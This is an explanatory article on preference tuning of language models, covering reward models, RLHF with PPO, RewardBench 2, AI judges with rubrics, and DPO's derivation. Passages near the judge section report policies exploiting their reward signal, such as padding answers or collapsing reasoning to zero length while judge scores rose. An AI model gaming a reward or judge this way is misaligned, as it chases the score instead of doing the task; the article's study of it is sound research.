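# Preference tuning of language models: reward models, DPO, ORPO, GRPO and the TRL library

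## Background: teaching a language model from preferences

Preference tuning is the part of training in which developers use judgements about a language model's answers, usually that one answer is better than another, to change which answers the model tends to give. It comes after pretraining, the long first phase of predicting the next word in text from the web, books and code, and usually after a shorter phase of imitating example answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used in 2022 to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The idea of learning from choices is older than language models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces it to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Every preference-tuning method raises the probability of some answers and lowers that of others.

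### The probability of an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. A program then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

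The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each taken given the prompt and the tokens before it. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09. Real answers can run to hundreds of tokens, and the product soon becomes too small for a computer to represent. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

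log π(y | x) = Σ log π(token | x, earlier tokens of y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and π is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over answers. In the example, the three logarithms are −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11, which add up to −2.41. No probability exceeds one, so each additional token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged. Lambert points out in *Course Prereqs* that sums are also easier to differentiate than products. This matters because training consists of differentiating quantities like this one and adjusting the network's weights accordingly.

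### What example answers leave out

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which differs from answering a question. In *Lecture 1*, Lambert gives two models the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The untuned Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms, and stops.

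Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is normally the first step from one kind of behaviour to the other. Developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model to raise the log-probability of each token in the answers. The loss, which training minimises, is the negative of the sum given above, taken over the answer's tokens only. The prompt's tokens affect the predictions but add nothing to the loss. Otherwise, the objective is the same as in pretraining, applied to different text.

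But imitation copies whatever mixture the examples contain. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should be able to recognise the misconception, but it shouldn't assert it in half of its answers. Selecting examples carefully helps, but it requires people who can write excellent answers, and judging is often easier than writing. Most readers can say which of two poems is better without being able to write either. Developers also can't express what people want from an answer as a formula to optimise, which is why Lambert calls preference data a "proxy signal".

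Comparisons also carry information about bad answers. SFT lowers the probability of everything other than the example, since probabilities must sum to one, but it doesn't distinguish harmful alternatives from those that are nearly as good. A comparison identifies a specific answer as worse, based on the answer as a whole.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared InstructGPT, which had gone through both SFT and preference training, with a baseline that had SFT alone. Their labellers preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time. The preference stage added prompts, so some of the gain may not come from the comparisons themselves. The judges also came from the team whose preferences had shaped the model. This is less of a concern than it seems, because labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to the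 original GPT-3 at about the same rate as the others.

Researchers disagree about how deeply tuning changes a model. The 2023 paper *LIMA* argued that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that later tuning only selects a format for conversation. Lambert agrees about where the knowledge comes from but rejects the label "just style transfer". He thinks a pretrained model has far more ability than early tuning recipes drew out, and that the work of tuning is mostly to draw out that ability.

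### From comparisons to scores

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt is a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. The preferred answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The rejected answer mentions light and "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator who picks the better answer may be a person or, increasingly, another language model. In this basic form, the label doesn't record why the annotator preferred that answer or by how much.

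Learning from such labels requires some assumption about how quality relates to choice. Nearly all the methods borrow one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score, called its reward r, and makes the chance of winning depend on the gap between the two scores:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

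The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. A developer fits the model by minimising −log σ(reward of preferred answer − reward of rejected answer), which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. RLHF uses this loss to train a separate reward model, and DPO (direct preference optimisation) uses it to train the policy itself.

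The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both does not change it. Since annotators compare answers to the same prompt, we cannot tell from the data whether an answer with a reward of 4 on one prompt is better than an answer with a reward of 2 on another.

The assumption is stronger than it looks. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the two score gaps of 1 add up to 2, so A has to beat C 88% of the time. People don't always choose this consistently. According to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course, their preferences drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, and can go in circles on complex questions. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three choices. A single number also has to stand for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness at once. The scores depend on whose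 choices are collected. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their 40 contractors and themselves, and did not claim to have captured human values more broadly.

### Higher reward, without moving too far

Training a policy only to produce high-scoring answers tends to go wrong, because the scores are estimates from a limited set of answers and become unreliable for answers unlike those. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model, usually as it stood after SFT, and penalise the policy during training for moving away from it. This copy is called the reference model, written π_ref.

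The usual measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)] over answers y drawn from π

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose only two answers are possible, the reference model gives each of them 50%, and training shifts the policy to 80% and 20%. The divergence is then 0.19. Swapping the two models gives 0.22, so KL divergence depends on their order and is not a true distance.

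There are too many possible answers to compute the divergence exactly, so trainers estimate it by sampling answers from the policy, computing each answer's log-probability under both models and averaging the differences. On a small sample, this estimate is noisy and can be negative. Many implementations instead use ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ is the reference model's probability of the answer divided by the policy's. This estimator, which John Schulman described in 2020, varies less and is never negative.

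The direction of the divergence also explains why the misconception causes trouble. Lambert shows in *Lecture 10* that minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence with the data first and the policy second. This divergence is an average over the data, and it grows very large when the data contain an answer to which the policy gives almost no probability. The best-fitting policy therefore gives probability to everything in the data, including errors. The penalty in preference tuning has the policy first, so only answers that the policy produces count towards it.

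Reward and penalty together give the objective from which both RLHF and DPO start:

maximise: average reward r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average runs over prompts in the dataset and answers drawn from the policy, and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy close to the answers on which the reward model is accurate. They say it also preserves variety, because a policy trained only to maximize reward could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

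This problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the better one has a reward higher by 1, and the reference model gives it only 10% of the time. The best policy gives the better answer 11% of the time with β = 10, 23% with β = 1, and above 99.9% with β = 0.1. An answer that has zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward. In this idealised form, tuning can only reweight answers the model could already produce, which fits Lambert's description of tuning as drawing abilities out.

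Some current recipes omit the penalty. When a program can check answers directly, the reward is harder to exploit than a learned score. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large open models of 2026, trained with no KL penalty towards a reference model. Lambert's own team tried a small penalty while training an agent for command-line work. It made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the team set β to zero.

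### Offline and online training

The objective does not specify where the answers used in training come from. An offline method, such as DPO in its original form, uses a fixed set of answers gathered and labelled beforehand. An online method, such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the reinforcement-learning algorithm in InstructGPT), has the current policy write new answers during training, scores them and uses the scores to update the policy. Offline training is simpler and takes less compute, because generating text is slow and new answers need a scorer. But the policy changes during offline training while the dataset stays the same, so any new mistakes the policy develops are never labelled. Developers can also work in rounds, collecting fresh comparisons on the latest policy and training again. Ouyang and colleagues said their procedure could be repeated this way.

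There is some evidence that the source of the answers matters in itself. Chu and colleagues (2025), whose results Lambert summarises, trained models to navigate using compass directions and then tested them with left and right. Reinforcement learning, which is online, raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT cut it to 1.3%. However, the two methods differ in several ways. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) separated these differences when studying a related question, how much a model forgets of its earlier skills. Training on the model's own answers accounted for the whole advantage of reinforcement learning, and making bad answers less likely had no discernible effect. This result on forgetting does not show that rejected answers are useless for teaching preferences, but it is a reason not to credit every benefit of these methods to the negative examples.

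### From InstructGPT to ready-made trainers

InstructGPT established a three-stage method in 2022: SFT on about 13,000 prompts, a reward model trained on rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, and PPO on another 31,000. Labellers preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In 2023, DPO removed the separate reward model and the sampling, and according to Lambert it was the dominant method for open models the following year. Sampling then returned with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. GRPO scores several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those above the group's average. It suited tasks with a verifiable reward, which is a score from a program that checks the answer, for instance by running unit tests on code. The Tülu 3 project named this approach reinforcement learning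 with verifiable rewards in November 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it famous with its R1 model in January 2025. Lambert (2026) reports in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that by 2026 developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one. Developers still use human preferences, but the methods for learning from them now change more slowly.

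Few developers write these methods from scratch. A library such as TRL, which Hugging Face maintains as open-source software, supplies each one as a trainer. The user chooses a method and provides a model, a dataset and settings such as β. The trainer then aligns each prediction with the token it predicts, leaves the prompt and padding out of the loss, and sums log-probabilities under one or two models. This code is easy to get wrong, and mistakes seldom stop a program from running. A wrong mask, for example, trains the model on the wrong tokens, and Lambert describes masking as the place "where silent bugs live". Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) reports that the library has more than 75 methods and 3 million downloads a month, compared with about 371,000 for torchtune, the next most downloaded in its comparison. Other popular tools, such as Unsloth and Axolotl, build directly on TRL's trainers,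 so a changed default in TRL can affect training runs by people who never installed TRL themselves.

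## Reward models and reinforcement learning from human feedback

In RLHF, people have to label the preference pairs only once. The reward model trained on those pairs can then score millions of new answers with one forward pass each, but errors in its scores carry over into the policy.

### Turning a language model into a scorer

At each token, a language model computes a list of several thousand numbers that represents the text so far. Its last layer converts the list into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a much smaller one that outputs a single number. They run the prompt and the complete answer through the network and take the number at the answer's last token, because the network has processed the whole answer only at that point. The other layers start with the language model's weights, so the reward model begins with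 what the language model learned about text. Ouyang and colleagues started from their SFT model.

Training then minimises the Bradley–Terry loss over the labelled pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the new scorer gives the preferred answer 0.4 and the rejected answer 1.0. The gap is −0.6, so the model assigns the annotator's actual choice a probability of σ(−0.6), or 35%, and the loss is 1.04. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is σ(gap) − 1, here −0.65. The update raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other's in proportion to the size of this slope. If the scores later reach 0.9 and 0.5, the predicted probability is 60%, the loss is 0.51 and the slope is −0.40. At a gap of 3, the loss and the size of the slope are both about 0.05, so the largest updates come from pairs that the model ranks incorrectly.

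The loss never reaches zero, so a network can keep lowering it by memorising pairs and widening the gaps between their scores. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs, with each answer appearing in several of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step solved the problem and reduced computation, since the network had to process each answer only once. Most developers since have also stopped after one pass. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found this too cautious in some cases, as eight of their eighteen best reward models had gone through the data twice.

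### Where the labels come from

OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance. A second group, whose labels OpenAI did not use for training, agreed on 77.3%. The reward models predicted a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller would have. Their accuracy was 72.4% for labellers whose comparisons were in the training data and 69.6% for other labellers.

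Some later projects collect comparisons more carefully. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators, with degrees required for science questions and software experience for code. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-step scale and gave a short written reason. Their agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, was 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But NVIDIA's team calculated this after keeping only the three closest judgements for each pair and discarding pairs on which even those three were far apart, so the figure describes agreement in the filtered dataset better than agreement among annotators in general.

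Users can judge answers to their own questions, while contractors have to guess what the user would prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair was written with access to facts about the user, and the other without. When ten participants repeated some of the comparisons three days later, they picked the same answer only 68% of the time (74% for strong preferences and 59% for slight ones). These figures are rough because they come from 75 repeated comparisons, but they suggest that part of the disagreement between annotators reflects inconsistency in each person's own choices. On the strong preferences, an AI judge predicted the users' choices 59.6% of the time and existing reward models 58.8%, even with the personal facts supplied. A scorer trained on other participants' choices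 reached 72.8%, close to the rate at which users repeated their own choices.

Language models are the cheapest annotators. Two widely used datasets of 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, took their labels from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, measured what different annotators add. Filtering extra pairs with AI judges alone raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and filtering with human annotators raised it by 2.3. Much of the benefit of human annotation came from checking the answers. In a second experiment, people who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points, while people with written guidelines, a search engine and AI assistants added 3.2.

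It is hard to say how much of the existing data is wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.6% of labels are wrong in HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA dataset; 39% in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker dataset; and 48% in SHP, which draws on online forums. If 50% were wrong, the labels would carry no information. Liu and colleagues have more direct evidence of errors. They reversed the labels on pairs that their filters had rejected, and training on the reversed pairs improved the scores.

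Annotators can disagree without either being wrong. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined samples of disputed pairs and found that people differed over length, layout, personal taste and whether a refusal was appropriate. The loss treats mistakes and differences of taste alike. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer one answer, the loss is lowest when that answer's reward is about 1 higher than the other's, which predicts the same split. Random mistakes therefore shrink the gaps between rewards without changing which answer scores higher, as long as they affect fewer than half the labels. Errors that consistently favor one kind of answer are more harmful, because the reward model learns them as if they were preferences.

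### Testing a reward model: RewardBench 2

The obvious test is to give a reward model answers of known quality and see whether it scores the better one higher. RewardBench, released in 2024, did this with pairs, and leading models soon passed 95%. Malik and colleagues built its successor to be harder. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users of chatbots. In most of the test, each prompt comes with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. The final score is the plain average over six areas:

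- factuality, where the wrong answers contain factual errors;
- precise instructions, such as a request to answer without using the letter "u";
- mathematics;
- safety, meaning correct choices about when to comply and when to refuse;
- focus, where the wrong answers drift from the question;
- ties, where several answers are equally good.

The questions on ties have more than one correct answer. For example, "red" and "green" are both correct when the question asks for a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should exceed the spread among the right ones. Otherwise a policy trained on the scores has more to gain from switching to the highest-scoring correct colour than from correcting a wrong answer.

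Models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. The table gives results from Malik et al. (2025) and Liu et al. (2025), with area scores rounded to whole numbers. The Skywork models are learned scorers with 8 billion parameters, while LMUnit and Gemini are language models acting as judges.

| Model | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
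| Skywork-Reward-V2, extra data | 86.5 | 88 | 68 | 83 | 97 | 99 | 84 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 84.1 | 85 | 66 | 78 | 97 | 98 | 81 |
| LMUnit 72B | 82.1 | 87 | 54 | 73 | 91 | 97 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 76 | 62 | 90 | 88 | 81 | 81 |

The top score has held up well. In a June 2026 comparison, *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reached 85.0 by giving a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, a library of rubrics, checklists and checking programs to consult. Without the library, the same model scored 81.1. Models can also have opposite strengths that an average doesn't show. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that a judge with learned written criteria scored 81.9 on precise instructions, against 64.1 for a Skywork scorer, but only 72.4 on safety, against Skywork's 96.7. The Skywork model had been trained on preference data made for safety.

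Developers care about these scores mainly as a forecast of how well a reward model will work in practice. The forecast is good for one use, best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, and the quality of the choices had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score.

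Benchmark scores are a much weaker predictor of how well a reward model will train a policy. The same team ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each run from a Tülu 3 SFT model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, near the 60.3 that DPO reached with the same preference data. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse. These had been built from a different model than the policy or trained on a different set of prompts than those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a leading reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

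*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse policies after training. *R-Align* (2026) describes two runs that trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with different AI judges, which had similar benchmark scores. The measured reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed. A reward model's size can matter more than its score. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a 72-billion-parameter reward model produced better chat policies than a 7-billion-parameter one. The policies trained with the smaller model gained partly by writing longer answers.

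One explanation is that accuracy counts every mistake equally. If a reward model ranks two answers in the wrong order but the policy almost never writes either, training hardly changes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors even help the policy learn. In its experiments, weighting mistakes by how much they harm training usually gave better predictions of the trained policy's performance, though the predictions could still be weak. A benchmark closer to the intended task may help more. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), which trained policies with 17 reward models, scores on a multilingual RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while scores on CARE, a test of cultural awareness, explained more than 60%.

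### One PPO update, step by step

Once developers have a reward model, they can train the policy against it. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the whole family of methods as multiplying the direction in which the weights would move to make a token more likely by a number for how good the token turned out to be. PPO is one way to estimate that number and keep each update small.

An update begins with a batch of prompts. The policy generates an answer to each, and the trainer records the probability the policy assigned to each token when generating it. The reward model then scores each finished answer. For example, a three-token answer might receive a score of 1.0.

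The trainer then applies the KL penalty. The reference model computes a probability for each token, and the trainer subtracts β times the policy's log-probability minus the reference model's. InstructGPT's trainer did this for each token. With β = 0.1, a token whose log-probability is 0.5 higher under the policy than under the reference model receives a penalty of 0.05. The trainer adds the reward model's score only at the last token.

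The trainer must now decide which tokens deserve credit. A value network predicts, at each point in the answer, how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token is how much better things went than the value network had predicted just before it. In the simplest version, that means adding up the rewards from this token onwards and subtracting the prediction:

| Token | Log-probability difference | Reward after penalty | Predicted reward to come | Advantage |
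|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.4 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.6 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.2 | −0.21 |

The answer did better than expected overall, but its last token has a negative advantage because the value network predicted 1.2 after two tokens and the answer received only 0.99. PPO will make the first two tokens more likely and the third less likely.

This version is noisy in long answers because each token gets credit for everything that happened after it. The alternative is to compare consecutive predictions. The second token raised the prediction from 0.6 to 1.2, so its advantage would be 0.6. This estimate is less noisy, but it is wrong whenever the value network is wrong. Generalised advantage estimation, the usual choice with PPO, blends the two methods with an adjustable weight.

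Last comes the update itself. Generating answers is slow, so PPO takes several gradient steps on the same batch, and with each step the policy moves further from the version that wrote the answers. Clipping limits this movement. For each token, let q be its current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min(q · A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

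where clip holds q between the two limits and ε is often 0.2. If the first token had a probability of 0.10, the objective rewards raising it to 0.12 and nothing beyond that. If the third token had a probability of 0.50, the objective stops rewarding reductions at 0.40. The minimum matters when a token has moved the wrong way, for example when a good token has become less likely. The clipped term then has no effect, and the gradient can bring the token back. On the first step q is 1 everywhere and clipping does nothing. It also has a different purpose from the KL penalty: clipping compares the policy with its own version from a moment ago, and the penalty compares it with the reference model throughout training.

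In the same steps, the trainer adjusts the value network's predictions towards the rewards that followed. For the first token, the network predicted 0.4 and the target is 0.94. The trainer then discards the answers, and the updated policy generates new ones.

All this requires four networks in memory. In a common set-up, a network in training takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimiser's records. A frozen network needs only the 2 bytes for the weight. If all four have 7 billion parameters, the memory comes to:

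| Network | Job | State | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | writes the answers | in training | 112 GB |
| Value network | predicts the reward to come | in training | 112 GB |
| Reward model | scores finished answers | frozen | 14 GB |
| Reference model | supplies the KL penalty | frozen | 14 GB |

The total of 252 GB exceeds the combined memory of three 80 GB graphics processors, even before counting the working memory for the text itself. The policy takes the most time to run because it generates one token after another, while the other networks process a finished answer in a single pass. Lambert cites the value network's memory use as one reason developers have turned to methods that do without it.

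### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even with their 175-billion-parameter policy, because it saved compute and they had found training a reward model at the larger size unstable. The value network started as a copy of the reward model, which had already been trained to score answers. They also mixed pretraining text into the PPO updates, because without it the policy got worse at some standard tasks, including translation and reading comprehension.

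Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarisation, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3, but it showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. The labels may have contributed to these uneven results, because the team told labellers to put helpfulness first during training and asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

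### AI judges and written rubrics

PPO needs a numerical reward for each answer, which can come from a learned scorer or from a verifiable check such as a unit test. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that verifiable rewards depend on there being a known right answer. Tasks such as writing a short story have no such answer, so developers increasingly use a language model as a judge, often called a generative reward model. The judge writes out its reasoning about an answer and then gives a verdict, which the trainer converts into a reward.

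Judges have improved as language models have. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o scored 64.9 on RewardBench 2 as a judge, while the much newer Qwen3.5-27B scored 81.1 without special training. Training can greatly improve a judge on a narrow task. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised one judge's accuracy on pairs of stories from 60.0% to 83.2%, measured against the choices of another AI judge that agreed with readers' votes on 79% of pairs. *RRC* (2026) argues that judges are better at ranking answers than at scoring them, and builds the reward from ranks. Large developers also use judges in practice. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report* lists the generative reward model from its RLHF stage among the models it released.

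A rubric lists the criteria for scoring an answer in advance, so the judge doesn't have to choose them. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), language models used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, and labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The judge can check the criteria one at a time, in which case the reward is the weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the total weight. With three criteria weighted 5, 3 and 1, an answer that meets the first two earns 8/9, or 0.89. The judge can also read the whole list and give one overall score.

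Rubrics suit requests with many explicit conditions. Chen and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.13 for a Skywork scorer, 0.41 for Qwen3.5-27B as a plain judge and 0.52 with their library of criteria and tools, on a test of ranking answers by how well they follow instructions. Pasting the library into the prompt lowered the average over three general benchmarks from 83.9 to 81.0, but the average rose to 86.2 when the judge looked up what it needed. The gains in trained policies were much smaller. A policy trained with their rewards averaged 45.9 on three instruction-following tests, against 44.7 for the closest earlier method.

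Judging takes more computation than scoring because the judge has to write text, but it is affordable on a small scale. An experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) used about 320 training prompts, with around seven expert-written criteria each, and the judgements from a Gemini model cost about $12 for 50 training steps. A check with a different judge was inconclusive. Relying on one judge is a general concern because a policy can learn to produce what that particular judge favours. *Judging the Judges* (2026) notes that most work on rubric rewards relies on a single fixed judge, and proposes using several for the training signal.

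Optimising against a judge also fails to control, and can worsen, whatever is missing from the judge's input. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training a judge and then optimising an Indian-language model against it. The model improved at knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, but on a task that required a bare phrase from a text, it began wrapping the phrase in a sentence. The judge received only final answers, and the length of the model's hidden reasoning began to drift. After a bonus was added for the shortest reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's scores rose. A target that discouraged both longer and shorter reasoning still cut the length by 60% and lowered the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by more than 25 points.

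## Direct preference optimisation

PPO needs a reward model because it trains on new answers, which nobody has labelled. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains only on the labelled pairs and needs no separate reward model. They derived its loss from the same objective as RLHF, and it depends only on how likely the two answers in each pair are under the policy and under the reference model.

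### From the RLHF objective to the loss

Take a single prompt. The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. Since the KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's answers, both parts fit into one bracket:

maximise: average of [r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))] over answers y drawn from π

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation:

minimise: average of [log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β]

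Now write π* for the known solution, the reference model reweighted by reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Z is a sum over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking the logarithm of π* and rearranging shows that the bracket equals log(π(y) / π*(y)) − log Z, so its average is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z. Z does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

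Suppose there are only two answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each of them a probability of 50%. With β = 1, the weights are 0.5 · e = 1.36 and 0.5, their sum Z is 1.86, and the best policy gives the answers probabilities of 73% and 27%. With β = 0.1, the better answer's weight is 0.5 · e^10, about 22,000 times the other's, and its probability rises to 99.995%.

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because the sum runs over every text the model could write. DPO avoids the problem by solving the formula for the reward instead of the policy:

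r(y) = β · log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · log Z

In the example with β = 1, the two log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62, and log Z is 0.62, which gives back the rewards 1 and 0. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β · log Z, so it cancels. What remains is a prediction of people's choices from probabilities that a computer can calculate. The last step replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training and adjusts the policy's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

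loss = −log σ(r̂(preferred) − r̂(rejected)), where r̂(y) = β · [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

The quantity r̂ is the implicit reward, and the loss is the one used to train a reward model, with r̂ in place of the scorer's output. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that rewards can be written this way without loss of generality, because every reward function differs from some implicit reward only by a term that depends only on the prompt. That term changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. Lambert notes that people often think DPO has no reward model, when it fits one whose weights are those of the policy.

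### What an update does to one pair

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical. Both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is 0.693 for every pair, however good or bad the answers are. Each update then moves the weights in this direction:

β · σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(preferred)) · [gradient of log π(preferred) − gradient of log π(rejected)]

The bracketed term raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The σ factor is the same weight as in reward-model training. It starts at 0.5, grows for pairs the policy ranks wrongly and shrinks towards 0 for pairs it has learned. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weight out, the model could degenerate.

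Here is one pair with β = 0.1, partway through training:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −22 | −26 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −20 | −30 |
| Change | +2 | −4 |
| Implicit reward | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The gap between the implicit rewards is 0.6, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is σ(0.6), or 65%. The loss is 0.437, and the weight on the next update is 0.35. The reference model already favoured the preferred answer by 4, but the loss depends only on changes relative to the reference model.

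In DPO, a small β lets the policy move a long way before the updates fade. To reach a gap of 1, the difference between the two log-probabilities has to change by 10 when β = 0.1, but only by 1 when β = 1.

### What DPO removes and what it gives up

DPO needs no reward model, no value network and no text generation during training. The policy and the reference model together take 126 GB, by the same accounting that gave 252 GB for PPO with four networks of 7 billion parameters each. Because the answers never change, a developer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, store them and unload the model. Lambert shows the whole loss in a few lines of code.

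In exchange, developers lose feedback on what the policy currently writes. Basic DPO also learns only from its labelled pairs, while PPO can learn from prompts without labels. The KL penalty is weaker too. PPO measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model on the policy's own answers. DPO's loss includes the penalty only through the formula for the optimal policy, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that this does not restrain the policy during training, before it reaches that optimum.

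In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. Most prompts have just two such answers, out of an astronomical number of possible ones. So if two policies give the dataset's answers the same probabilities, DPO assigns them the same loss, even if one of them writes nonsense the rest of the time.

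### When DPO and RLHF agree

DPO solves the same problem as RLHF under three conditions. First, people's choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model, which reward models also assume. Second, the data must contain enough choices to estimate their probabilities. If each pair has a single label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best, whatever the value of β. IPO changes the loss for this reason. Third, the answers in the dataset must cover what a policy might write. Raheja and Pochhi cite a 2024 theorem by Song and colleagues showing that offline methods such as DPO need coverage of every policy that training could reach, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the best policy.

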